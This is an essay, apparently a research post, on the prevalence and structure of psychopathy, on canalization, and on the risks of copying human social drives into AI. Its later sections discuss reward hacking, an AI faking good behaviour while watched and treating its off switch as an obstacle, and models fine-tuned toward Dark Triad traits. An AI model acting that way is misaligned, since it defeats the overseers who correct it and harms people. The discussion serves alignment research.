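Some definitions also partly determine the measured rate. Three of the studies counted anyone who scored above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of the reference group will score that high, whatever the questionnaire measures.

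The psychiatrist Jeremy Coid and his colleagues surveyed 638 people aged 16 to 74 in British households, using a 12-item version of the checklist with a maximum score of 24. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reported that 0.6 percent, equivalent to about four people in the sample, reached the cut-off of 13. *The distribution of psychopathy among a household population* (Coid and Yang, 2008) used the same data to find the score at which social and behavioural problems start to rise steeply. That score was 11.3, and 3.6 percent of people exceeded it. The lower threshold therefore gave an estimate six times as high, although differences in weighting may account for some of this.

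A household survey misses prisoners, among whom psychopathy is much more common. But Britain imprisons only about one adult in 500, so including them would barely change the result.

Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions of psychopathy to one personality questionnaire. The definitions required extreme scores on most of the traits that are important in each theory of psychopathy. Few of the 682 participants qualified under any definition. However, the participants were relatives and friends of psychology students, who may have been less likely to invite callous people.

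| People studied | Definition of psychopathy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 11,497 adults in 16 samples | Varied | 4.5% |
| Samples from the row above rated with Hare's checklists | Varied cut-offs | 1.2% |
| 638 people in British households | 13 or more out of 24 | 0.6% |
| The same 638 people | Above 11.3 out of 24 | 3.6% |
| 682 Spanish adults | Extreme on most of the relevant traits | About 0.55% |

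A reasonable working estimate is that about 1 percent of people have severe psychopathy. The share with no concern for anyone could be smaller, because psychopathy scores also depend on how disorderly a person's life is. It could be larger if many callous people lead orderly lives and so never score highly.

### A separate type or the end of a scale

Some differences between people are categories, such as being pregnant or not, and others are scales, such as height. If psychopathy were a category, we might suspect that something specific had broken. Kliem, Krieg and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, explain that differences on a scale more likely result from many risk factors that add up and interact, whereas a category can result from one specific cause or from development splitting into separate paths.

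Researchers use taxometric methods to test whether psychopaths are a separate type of person or one end of a scale. Suppose they are a separate type, and both callousness and lying are much more common among them. The two traits would then be only weakly related within a group of only psychopaths, or only other people, but strongly related in a mixed group, because both depend on a person's type. Researchers can therefore rank people by another trait, such as impulsiveness, and check whether the link between callousness and lying peaks where the two types are about equally common. If psychopathy is a scale, no such peak should appear.

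Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, tested whether psychopathy is a separate category or a continuous scale, using checklist scores from 4,865 male prisoners in North America. They also compared the scores with simulated data that either did or did not contain a hidden category. The results consistently favoured a scale, including among Black and white prisoners separately and at each level of prison security. Nineteen percent of the men scored 30 or more, the cut-off that Hare, one of the researchers, had proposed. A separate type of about that size should have been easy to detect. The researchers recommended that lawyers stop calling defendants psychopaths and describe them as "high on measures of psychopathy".

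Four earlier studies had reported a category, but Guay and colleagues blame their methods. In one, the researchers had added 60 young offenders to a sample of mostly schoolchildren. Combining such different groups can make a category appear where none exists.

Kliem's team analysed anonymous questionnaires from 3,878 German ninth-graders and found that callous-unemotional traits vary by degree. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) reviewed 317 results from taxometric analyses, which test whether people differ by degree or fall into separate categories. The results covered all kinds of psychological differences, and those favouring degree outnumbered those favouring categories five to one. They named six conditions that might be categories, including autism and problem gambling, but psychopathy was not among them.

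These tests would miss a very small category. Kliem and colleagues tested for categories containing between 2.5 and 97.5 percent of the children, so they would have missed a type that made up one child in 200. Guay's team points out that a scale of behaviour can also hide separate causes. Height forms a smooth scale, yet a few very short people are short because of a single mutation.

### The other end of the scale

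If caring varies along a scale, some people should care far more than average. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. The university's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* reports that the right amygdala was larger in donors than in 20 people who had never donated an organ, and responded more to frightened faces. Donors were also better at recognising fear. *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* describes this pattern as the opposite of the one in psychopaths. But the evidence for a small or underactive amygdala in psychopathy is inconsistent, which weakens the comparison.

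Marsh and her colleagues later studied a much larger group. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 people who had donated a kidney, part of their liver or bone marrow, risked their lives to rescue someone, or worked for humanitarian organisations. Five of the six groups scored higher than the ordinary adults on honesty-humility, a trait that includes reluctance to exploit others. Four groups reported less personal distress in emergencies, which fits the idea that sharing someone's distress can get in the way of helping.

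Of the participants, 275 also chose between keeping money and giving it to people at different social distances, a task similar to the sharing game that the South African women with amygdala damage played. Generosity fell more slowly with distance in four groups of altruists than in ordinary adults. Among people who had given a kidney to a stranger, the estimated rate of decline, k, was about a quarter of the ordinary adults' rate.

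No other trait, including empathy and psychopathy, distinguished more than three of the six groups. This fits poorly with the idea of a single line running from psychopaths to altruists, with most people in the middle, which Sonne and Gash (2018) propose in *Psychopathy to Altruism* but do not measure. *Psychopathy and Pride* also reports that people who had behaved heroically were more likely to have behaved antisocially, perhaps because fearlessness helps with both.

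Organ donors seem to fit the idea better than rescuers do. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) found that 61 kidney donors cared more than 58 similar people about preventing harm, but not about other moral concerns such as loyalty. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) found greater empathic ability in 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger. Those donors also gave away about 10 percent of their income, compared with under 4 percent in the general population sample. The study's 119 members of the effective altruism movement gave about 16 percent and stood out for reasoning rather than empathic ability, so people can apparently become very generous in more than one way.

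Ordinary human concern is probably in the middle of the possible range, since the donors suggest that people can care much more than normal. If evolution had pushed caring to its maximum, people could fall below the normal level but hardly anyone could rise far above it.

### Small shifts and severe cases

On a scale, a small change in the average can greatly increase the number of extreme cases. Suppose a lack of caring follows a bell curve, and everyone beyond some cut-off counts as severe. Let t be the distance from the average to the cut-off, in standard deviations, and d the size of a shift that makes everybody less caring. Then the share of severe cases is

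share = 1 − Φ(t − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. If 1 percent of people are severe cases at the start, t is about 2.33. With a stricter cut-off that only one person in 1,000 exceeds, t is about 3.09.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Share beyond the 1% cut-off | Share beyond the 0.1% cut-off | Share of the original population who were more caring than the new average |
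|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 69% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 98% |

If everyone's caring fell by one standard deviation, severe cases would become nine times as common and very severe cases 18 times as common. A prison psychologist who met only severe cases might conclude that something had suddenly broken, although most people would still be well within the original range.

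The model could explain a difference between the sexes in the same way. Sanz-García's 2021 analysis found psychopathy in 7.9 percent of men and 2.9 percent of women. A difference of about half a standard deviation between men's and women's averages would produce this gap. But the Spanish survey found no significant difference between the sexes, so the gap may be smaller than in the pooled figures.

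A shift of half a standard deviation pushes only 2.4 percent of people over the 1 percent cutoff, all of whom were already close to it. The same perturbation can therefore have no visible effect on one child and cause a severe lack of caring in another, depending on their other genes and their upbringing.

Coid and Yang interpret the steep rise in problems above a score of 11.3 as a transition from a normal state to a clinical one. The rise could also come from several risk factors whose effects multiply. Suppose someone ends up in prison only if they lack concern, lack self-control, have violent friends and get caught. If each has a 10 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. Doubling each chance makes prison 16 times as likely without any transition. The checklist also counts antisocial behaviour, so high scorers are bound to have more behavioural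 problems.

The model estimates how many severe cases a shift in caring would produce, but it cannot predict how large a shift a particular change in wiring would cause. A slightly weaker response to distress might lower someone's caring by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a missing circuit might lower it by five.

### How development stays on course

The British biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the idea of canalization in 1942. He compared development to a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. If a small push sends the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back to the bottom, but a harder push sends it over the ridge and into a different valley.

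Development can correct itself in several ways. With redundancy, a second component does much the same job as the first, as monoamine oxidase B may partly do for men who lack monoamine oxidase A. With feedback, the result of a process influences the process, as when a child who has stopped growing during an illness grows unusually fast afterwards. With compensation, other parts change to make up for a loss. For example, after someone donates a kidney, the remaining one grows and filters more blood.

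Biologists have studied this in fruit flies. A mother fly deposits a product of the gene bicoid at the front of each egg, and cells form head or body parts depending on how much of it reaches them. Mothers with extra copies of the gene lay eggs that contain too much of the product, so the head region of the early embryo is too large. In 1997 Jonathan Minden and his colleagues reported that such embryos still grew into normal larvae and adults. More cells than usual died in the oversized region, and fewer died in the regions it had squeezed. But when mothers had six copies of the gene instead of two, fewer embryos survived.

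A canalized trait may therefore be unaffected by small disturbances but fail when a disturbance exceeds what development can repair. Whether the trait looked robust or fragile in an experiment would depend on the size of the disturbance.

Canalization can also hide genetic differences. In the 1950s Waddington briefly heated fly pupae, and some grew into adults missing a wing vein. He bred from these flies and repeated the treatment. After more than a dozen generations, some flies lacked the vein even without the heat. The original population must already have contained variants that could remove the vein, but they had no visible effect during normal development.

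If caring responded similarly, a disturbance would make people vary more rather than shift them all in one direction. If the average stayed the same and the standard deviation grew by a fifth, the share of people beyond the 1 percent cut-off would rise to about 2.6 percent, and some people would become more caring than before.

### Is caring canalized?

The rarity of severe lack of caring is not by itself evidence of canalization. On any bell-shaped scale, whether of height or of caring, few people fall far from the average. Researchers also choose the cut-off for severe cases, so their rarity partly reflects that choice.

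A strongly canalized trait, such as the number of legs, hardly varies between people. Caring varies a great deal, and twin studies link much of the variation in callousness to genetic differences, so ordinary genetic differences evidently affect how much people care. Development might still protect some minimum of concern while letting caring vary above it, but a bell curve can explain why severe cases are rare without any such protection.

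Some losses did less damage than expected, as in S.M. and the voles born without the oxytocin receptor. These cases are more direct evidence that development can compensate, although the lost part may never have been essential. Any compensation has limits, since most children with early frontal damage did not recover their concern for others.

Researchers could run a better test, similar to the fly experiment, by breeding animals with 100, 80, 60 and 40 percent of a care circuit's normal function from birth and measuring how they treated their young. If care stayed level at first as function fell and then dropped, that would be good evidence of canalization, while a steady decline would favour the idea that care simply scales with the circuit's function. The experiment that killed galanin cells in mice comes closest, but it used adults and too few animals to distinguish the two patterns.

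### Three evolutionary explanations

Natural selection may keep severe lack of caring rare by removing the genetic variants that cause it. Human children depend on adults for many years, and Sonne and Gash argue that this long dependence favours altruism. But extreme generosity to strangers reduces fitness, so selection may act against both extremes, which biologists call stabilizing selection. This may also favour genes that buffer development against disruption, as Waddington thought, but it doesn't have to. Even without that buffering, an easily disrupted mechanism for caring can look reliable in a population if selection keeps removing the variants that disrupt it.

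The psychologist Linda Mealey offered a different explanation in 1995. She proposed that some people inherit a disposition to cheat, which succeeds only while it is uncommon, because people trust strangers less when cheats are common. If cheating works when one person in 100 cheats but not when one in ten does, the share of cheats will settle somewhere in between. Mealey thought that a second, larger group became antisocial mainly because of their circumstances, and that its size would vary between societies.

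If Mealey is right, evolution has preserved two ways of treating other people, and a fairly small inherited difference might determine which one a child develops. We could then infer little from the rarity of psychopathy about what a random fault would do. But her theory most naturally predicts that psychopaths are a distinct type, and the taxometric studies have found that psychopathy varies by degree. The theory could still be right if many genes each push a person slightly towards cheating.

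Byrnes also doubts the theory because people who live together for years learn one another's characters whether or not they are on their guard. He adds that psychopathy is roughly as common as schizophrenia, and schizophrenia is unlikely to have helped hunter-gatherers. He prefers the idea that this kind of selection maintains variety in many aspects of personality, and that a few children receive an unlucky combination that puts them at the far end of the range. This fits the evidence for a scale better, and it doesn't require that people who care about nobody had a special advantage.

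Rare harmful mutations are a third possible cause. New ones arise in each generation, and selection takes time to remove them. If one such mutation could abolish caring, the value generator would be fragile in at least some places.

| Explanation of rarity | Pattern we would expect | Implication for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection against both extremes | A scale with few people at either end | Unclear; development may be well buffered, or selection may keep removing faults |
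| A cheating strategy that pays while rare | A distinct type that is otherwise healthy | Little evidence either way about random faults; an inherited switch might be sensitive |
| New harmful mutations | Scattered severe cases, often with other problems and ordinary siblings | Fragile to particular mutations |

The rarity of psychopathy puts only a weak limit on how many mutations can abolish caring. Geneticists estimate that roughly one newborn in ten has a new mutation that disables one copy of a gene, out of about 20,000 genes. If losing one copy of any of 100 particular genes abolished caring, about one newborn in 2,000 would lack it because of a new mutation. A survey of 638 people would probably include none of them, even though caring in this example is very fragile.

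Family studies could find cases of severe lack of caring that have a separate, rare cause. In 2016 Abraham Reichenberg and his colleagues used Swedish records to compare the siblings of people with different degrees of intellectual disability. Siblings of mildly disabled people tended to have below-average intelligence, as expected if mild disability is the low end of ordinary variation. Siblings of severely disabled people had about average intelligence, which points to causes that do not run in the family, such as new mutations. Twin studies of callousness suggest that most very callous children are, like mildly disabled people, at the extreme of ordinary variation. But the "very callous" group in such a study includes several children in every hundred, so a separate cause that affected one child in 2,000 would go unnoticed.

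## What a small error in copied drives would do to an AI

People with unusual innate drives still have most of the usual ones, along with a human body and usually a human family. A machine with drives copied from people might have none of these advantages. Steven Byrnes, who has spent years studying how to write such drives into code, expects any copy to contain errors. These could leave the machine a little less kind than a person or indifferent to everyone, depending largely on what kind of errors they are.

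### Copying the drives

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns the way he thinks the brain does. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that decides which events count as good or bad, as the hypothalamus and brainstem do in people. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he points out that learning alone would not supply decent motives. If its reward were always zero, MuZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

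He proposes to work out which human drives lead to compassion and decency, edit them, and install the result in an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, machines that resemble them closely enough should be able to as well. He would leave out whatever produces bloodlust or teenage angst. He doesn't think a good upbringing could replace the drives, since some wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving homes from birth have still mauled people.

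Byrnes doubts that the copy would be complete. He suggests that researchers can realistically hope to understand perhaps 20 percent of the circuitry, the part responsible for 80 percent of human social intuitions and behaviour. He took these numbers from a common rule of thumb rather than estimating them. Nobody knows whether the remaining 20 percent of behaviour would be only minor habits or would include the reluctance to hurt strangers.

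The machine would also fall outside the human range in other ways. It would have no human childhood, and it could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. We therefore couldn't predict its behaviour just by looking at people, and its designers would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form values. Byrnes compares this theory to a textbook that nobody has written.

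Even a well-understood drive could be coded incorrectly. The machine needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can read, it has to use them when it thinks about people, and those thoughts have to trigger the reward. Programmers could search the machine's learned model of the world for its concept of happiness and label it. If they labelled its concept of smiling by mistake, the machine would care about smiling instead of happiness, even if everything else worked perfectly.

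### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes now gives separate names to four effects of his friend-or-enemy circuit.

| | The other person feels something | The other person feels something about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friends to like and respect you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights |

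In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes illustrates Approval Reward by describing a conversation with a woman called Zoe. When they pay attention to each other, her good mood feels good to him and her bad mood feels bad, so he comes to want her to like what he does. He thinks this grows over time into pride, respect for social norms and a self-image that people try to live up to.

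Byrnes would probably leave the two hostile rewards out of a machine by making everyone register as a friend. The machine would not need spite to stop a bully, because sympathy for the victim and some planning would be enough. But if it understands other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, it might need some spite of its own to recognise spite in others. Byrnes therefore considers keeping a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

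Leaving out Approval Reward would be much more dangerous. Sympathy Reward alone produces a wish for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and a powerful machine with only that wish would look for the most effective way to fulfil it. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with matter that feels pleasure. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that systems built to find reward-maximising plans normally behave this way. Given the goal "it's good if the human is happy", such a system tries to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, which drugging the human would do.

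This machine would have all the sympathy its designers intended but would cause harm because it lacked the usual checks on that sympathy. Williams syndrome is a much milder human example of warmth without those checks, and it mostly endangers the people who have it. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward provides the check in most adults, because they take pride in respecting what other people want for themselves.

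Approval Reward might stop working in a very powerful machine, however. A superintelligence could win admiration by deserving it, but it could also brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A machine far cleverer than everyone around it could think of lies that nobody would discover.

Byrnes argues the point with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash. Byrnes also hates the thought of being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, which suggests that he values honesty for its own sake. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. History gives this hope limited support. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led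 Singapore for decades, as a powerful man who stayed fairly sane and humble, but it is easy to think of rulers who did not.

The strength of each reward matters too. If Sympathy Reward is far too strong, the machine forces bliss on everyone, and if it is far too weak, it has no effect. Byrnes infers that some range in between must work, but he doesn't know where it lies. The harm from a small error also depends on how wide that range is. If sympathy could be anywhere between half and twice its ideal strength, an error of 10 percent would hardly matter, but if the range were only 5 percent wide, the same error could be disastrous. People differ considerably in how strongly they respond to distress, and few are indifferent or forcibly benevolent, so the human range seems fairly wide. It may be narrower for a machine with the power to act on one wish at everyone's expense.

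### Who counts

The gate in Byrnes's formula has to recognise who is human. He suspects that people have inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and gentle touch, which reliably let relatives, but not bacteria, trigger their social drives. Individuals and cultures differ over the beings in between, and some people care about the feelings of flies. The beings that trigger someone's social drives make up their "moral circle".

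An AI whose circle of compassion was too wide might use resources that people needed on the welfare of teddy bears. If the circle was too narrow, the AI might feel about some people as most of us feel about bacteria. This second error is worse, and it could happen even if the compassion circuit worked perfectly. If the detector missed only 1 percent of people, the AI would be indifferent to about 80 million of them.

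Learning would probably fill in some of these gaps. People's inborn detectors must also be crude, yet most of us extend some concern to strangers we know only from the news. But Byrnes points out that this is not automatic, because people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and the decision depends partly on which feels better. A machine that found it unpleasant to think about some group's suffering could learn to stop thinking of them as people.

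Engineers can already build good detectors for faces and voices. But a powerful machine would encounter most people as names, records and statistics, and it is less clear what would trigger the copied drives for someone who appears only as a row in a database. Byrnes would also tune the detectors to humans and protect animals through people's wishes. Anyone who believes that animals matter in their own right would call this an error, even if the code did exactly what he intended.

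### Could empathy come for free?

If Millidge is right that empathy is a by-product of ordinary learning, engineers would have much less to copy. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he suggests that even an AI with a purely selfish reward function might develop some concern for people, provided it represented their experiences much as it represented its own. Designers could train it on human writing, adjust its internal representations so that people seemed more like itself, and test how far its empathy extended. Its compassion would not depend on any single line of code, so an error in one line would be less likely to remove it.

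Millidge admits that a machine with no body, spread across data centres, may not see itself as very similar to a person. His argument also doesn't cover a planner that can look up the exact reward of any imagined situation, because such a planner has no learned reward estimate that could generalise to other people.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes objects that further learning would remove the spillover, which he claims wouldn't last five minutes. His objection applies to machines as well as brains.

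One reader suggested that young, dependent animals might keep caring about others because the well-being of others predicts their own. Byrnes answered that people drop such habits when their circumstances change. He was not allowed to drive as a child, for example, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. If he is right, an AI that valued its programmers only because it depended on them would stop valuing them once it no longer needed them.

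Millidge agreed with other readers that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect. He meant the effect as a starting point that designers could strengthen. This largely removes his theory's advantage for copying, because if designers have to protect the spillover from later learning, they need a mechanism to do it, and they could get that wrong too.

His theory could still save some work, because Byrnes accepts that the brain's codes for "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" still overlap after the spillover of motivation has gone. Engineers might therefore get a machine that understands feelings with little extra effort, but they would still have to build the part that makes it care about them.

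### A misprint and a reconstruction

Common genetic variants seem to shift empathy only slightly, and voles without an oxytocin receptor can still bond. These findings don't show that a slightly wrong copy of the human drives would also be fine, because a mutation and an engineer's mistake are different kinds of change.

A mutation is a small change to a design that has worked for generations. It can do serious harm, but most mutations don't. An engineer who copies human drives has to infer the design from how people behave, like someone who tastes a cake and tries to write down the recipe. They may make one drive slightly too strong, and they may never discover that another exists.

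A mutation usually alters one part of a design and leaves the rest alone. Natural selection has removed many of the variants that did serious harm, and development can compensate for some faults, an ability biologists call canalization. A set of drives that engineers rewrote for an AI would have neither protection. It could contain many errors at once, no earlier generations would have shown which combinations fail, and its other parts would not have evolved to make up for a missing one. It would also lack any drive the engineers didn't know about, whereas ordinary genetic differences seldom remove a whole drive.

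Errors in an AI would also spread differently. A child with a harmful mutation grows up among people who don't have it and can protect themselves, but every copy of an AI would have the same fault.

Engineers have the great advantage of being able to test a design deliberately and correct it. Nobody can raise children with compassion set to 80, 100 and 120 percent of normal, but programmers could try all three settings in a machine and repair the worst version the same day. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which researchers train a system, watch what it does, and if it misbehaves, switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. He thinks the loop works well today and will for some time.

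In 2019, OpenAI researchers were using human ratings to train a language model when a coding mistake flipped the sign of its reward. The mistake also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluent English but was trained to get the worst possible rating. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, because the raters had instructions to score such text very low. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. In Byrnes's formula, a flipped sign would turn compassion into spite. But this model could only write text, so the researchers could simply correct the code.

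Byrnes expects the debugging loop to fail once a machine plans well enough to treat the off switch as an obstacle. Until then, the developers would see better and better demonstrations and might conclude that they had solved the problem. After that, the machine would behave well while they were watching and act on its real motives later. A manipulative prisoner has a similar incentive to fake remorse when talking to a psychologist.

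Testing should therefore be most useful against errors that show up early, in weak systems, such as a reward of roughly the right kind but the wrong strength. It would be much less useful if the missing drive were one that restrains people who have power, because a weak system has no power and so wouldn't show the error.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks designers have more room for error than this suggests. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that an AI's scruples don't have to be especially human, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. On this view, a machine could have a badly distorted copy of human sympathy, or none, and still reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples permit.

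### Underweighting a value and leaving it out

A simple calculation shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose a machine divides 10 units of some resource between two things that people value, such as comfort and freedom. If comfort gets x units and freedom gets y, the true value is

V = √x + √y

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of comfort or freedom adds less than the one before. The best division is 5 and 5, for a value of 4.472. If the machine's copy of human values gives freedom only 90 percent of its proper weight, the machine will maximise √x + 0.9√y and choose about 5.52 units of comfort and 4.48 of freedom. The true value of that division is 4.466, about 0.14 percent less than the best.

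The loss is small because, near the best division, moving half a unit from freedom to comfort adds almost as much value as it removes. But if the copy leaves freedom out, the machine puts all 10 units into comfort, and the value falls to √10, or about 3.16, a loss of 29 percent.

In general, if the copy gives freedom a weight of w, the share of the value lost is

loss = 1 − (1 + w) / √(2(1 + w²))

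The result is worse if each good is worth little without the other. Let the true value be √(xy), which is zero whenever either good is missing, and let the copy maximise √(x·yʷ). The loss is then

loss = 1 − 2√w / (1 + w)

| Weight the copy gives to freedom | Loss if the goods add up, √x + √y | Loss if each needs the other, √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 22.6% | 42.5% |
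| 0 | 29% | 100% |

A copy with slightly wrong weights does well in both cases, but one that omits something does badly, and all the value is lost if the other goods depend on what it left out. Byrnes's heroin drips are an example, since most people would see little value in a life of constant pleasure with no freedom.

### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so the robot has to trade features off against each other. If its optimisation converges, every feature left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of those features were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and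 use the freed resources to raise an included feature, so it would not have finished optimising.

They illustrate this with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. The sum of the squares cannot exceed 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, equally weighted, and no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each, none of the other two, and a total of 14.1. That is again a loss of 29 percent, because the mathematics is the same. In their simulation, the total rose at first and then fell, whichever two features the objective included, so early results can look good even when the objective is incomplete.

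The loss stops at 29 percent only because nothing can fall below zero, whereas people's lives can go very badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the harm has no limit. If, for every level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, and an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimisation will eventually push total value below any level. Roughly, the first condition means that no amount of one feature can make up for unlimited losses of another.

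The robot in this model pursues its objective without limit, and nobody intervenes. If the person can instead update the objective at regular intervals, they can end up better off even if the robot behaves as badly as its current objective permits. This supports the engineer's case for testing and correcting, but the model leaves out Byrnes's worry that the robot might try to stop the person from changing its objective.

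In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with nine faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood sugar control and a video game, and measured how well the agents did by the true reward. For most of the faulty rewards, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Type of error | Faulty rewards tested | Faulty rewards that led to misaligned behaviour |
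|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different measure of what the designers wanted | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, applied to only part of the situation | 1 | 1 |

The pattern fits the calculation. The simulated government scored badly on the true reward when it ignored the political cost of restrictions, but not when it gave health too little weight. But Pan and colleagues chose the nine errors themselves, so the counts don't show how often errors of each type cause harm. One supposedly harmless weighting error, in the video game, lowered the true score when the agent trained for longer.

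Some failures appeared suddenly as the networks got larger. In one simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to let their cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramp stuck. Four of the nine rewards produced such a jump, even though the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. A copy of human drives could likewise agree with the original in almost every ordinary situation, and a more capable machine might then find the situations where they differ.

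Later work shows that slight errors can sometimes do great harm too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stop at a stepping stone on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it has another chance. If the reward function mistakenly gives a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the agent can earn an average of M/20 by staying there. This is more than it would average by pursuing the goal, so it never pursues it.

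The faulty stepping stone is as small an error as the one that caused a 0.14 percent loss, but it rewards something with no value of its own, and the agent can collect that reward forever. Underweighting freedom distorted a choice between two things that people really want. A machine with copied social drives could make a mistake about approval similar to the stepping stone error. Thanks are normally a sign that someone has helped, but a machine that found thanks slightly too rewarding in themselves might settle for collecting them without helping.

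One response to such an error is to limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on this idea, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. A person who cares a little too much about being thanked is usually only annoying, partly because they get tired, have other wants and can't think of every way to be thanked. A machine with the same error but fewer of these limits could do more harm.

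### Training a language model to be callous

Researchers can change a language model on purpose and see what happens. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the "Dark Triad" traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others). They first tested 318 people online, and those who scored high on psychopathy reported less concern for others and more enjoyment of their suffering.

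The researchers then further trained seven language models on the most extreme answers to questionnaires that measure the three traits. The training set for Machiavellianism had only 36 items. The researchers also trained versions on the opposite answers, and versions on all three traits combined, which made 56 models in all. Finally, they gave the models a different personality questionnaire, moral dilemmas and chances to lie for gain.

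| Measure | Before training | After psychopathic answers | After Machiavellian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 |
| Not enjoying others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.39 |
| Agreed to harm that both moral rules and consequences forbid | 22.3% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| Lies for gain, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

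The models became more callous on tests they had not trained on, while their cognitive empathy stayed about the same or rose slightly, as in many psychopathic people. Training on the opposite answers made the models less callous than before. But the change was not very specific, since models trained on Machiavellian answers scored higher on psychopathy than those trained on psychopathic answers.

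Lulla and colleagues also overstate how closely the language models match people. They call the enjoyment of others' suffering the central link between the three traits, but in their own analysis a lack of compassion was more central. Their statistical model of human narcissism predicted new participants' scores less accurately than guessing the average, so there was no reliable pattern for the narcissistic language models to match. The language models also had to answer the tests with numbers or yes-or-no choices, though their training had made them worse at following ordinary instructions.

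The experiment is still a reason not to judge the size of a change by the amount of data behind it. The models were trained on only thirty-six questions, but every answer was as extreme as the questionnaire allowed. This training also came at the end, after the models had learned from human writing how callous people talk, so it may mainly have changed which kind of person they imitated.

A faulty copied drive would shape everything a machine learned from the start, whereas the researchers gave a finished system only a brief, one-sided experience. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, which is why they are not ruthless by default. A brain-like AGI would have no such store of human behaviour to imitate, so its decency would have to come from its reward function.

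A closer test would be to train many agents from scratch, each with a slightly different social reward, and compare how they treat others. Byrnes plans to study people instead, by comparing the large literature on personality with his theory that innate drives differ in strength from person to person. If he could show how a somewhat weaker drive in a child leads to a particular kind of adult, engineers would know better how accurately they need to copy the drives.
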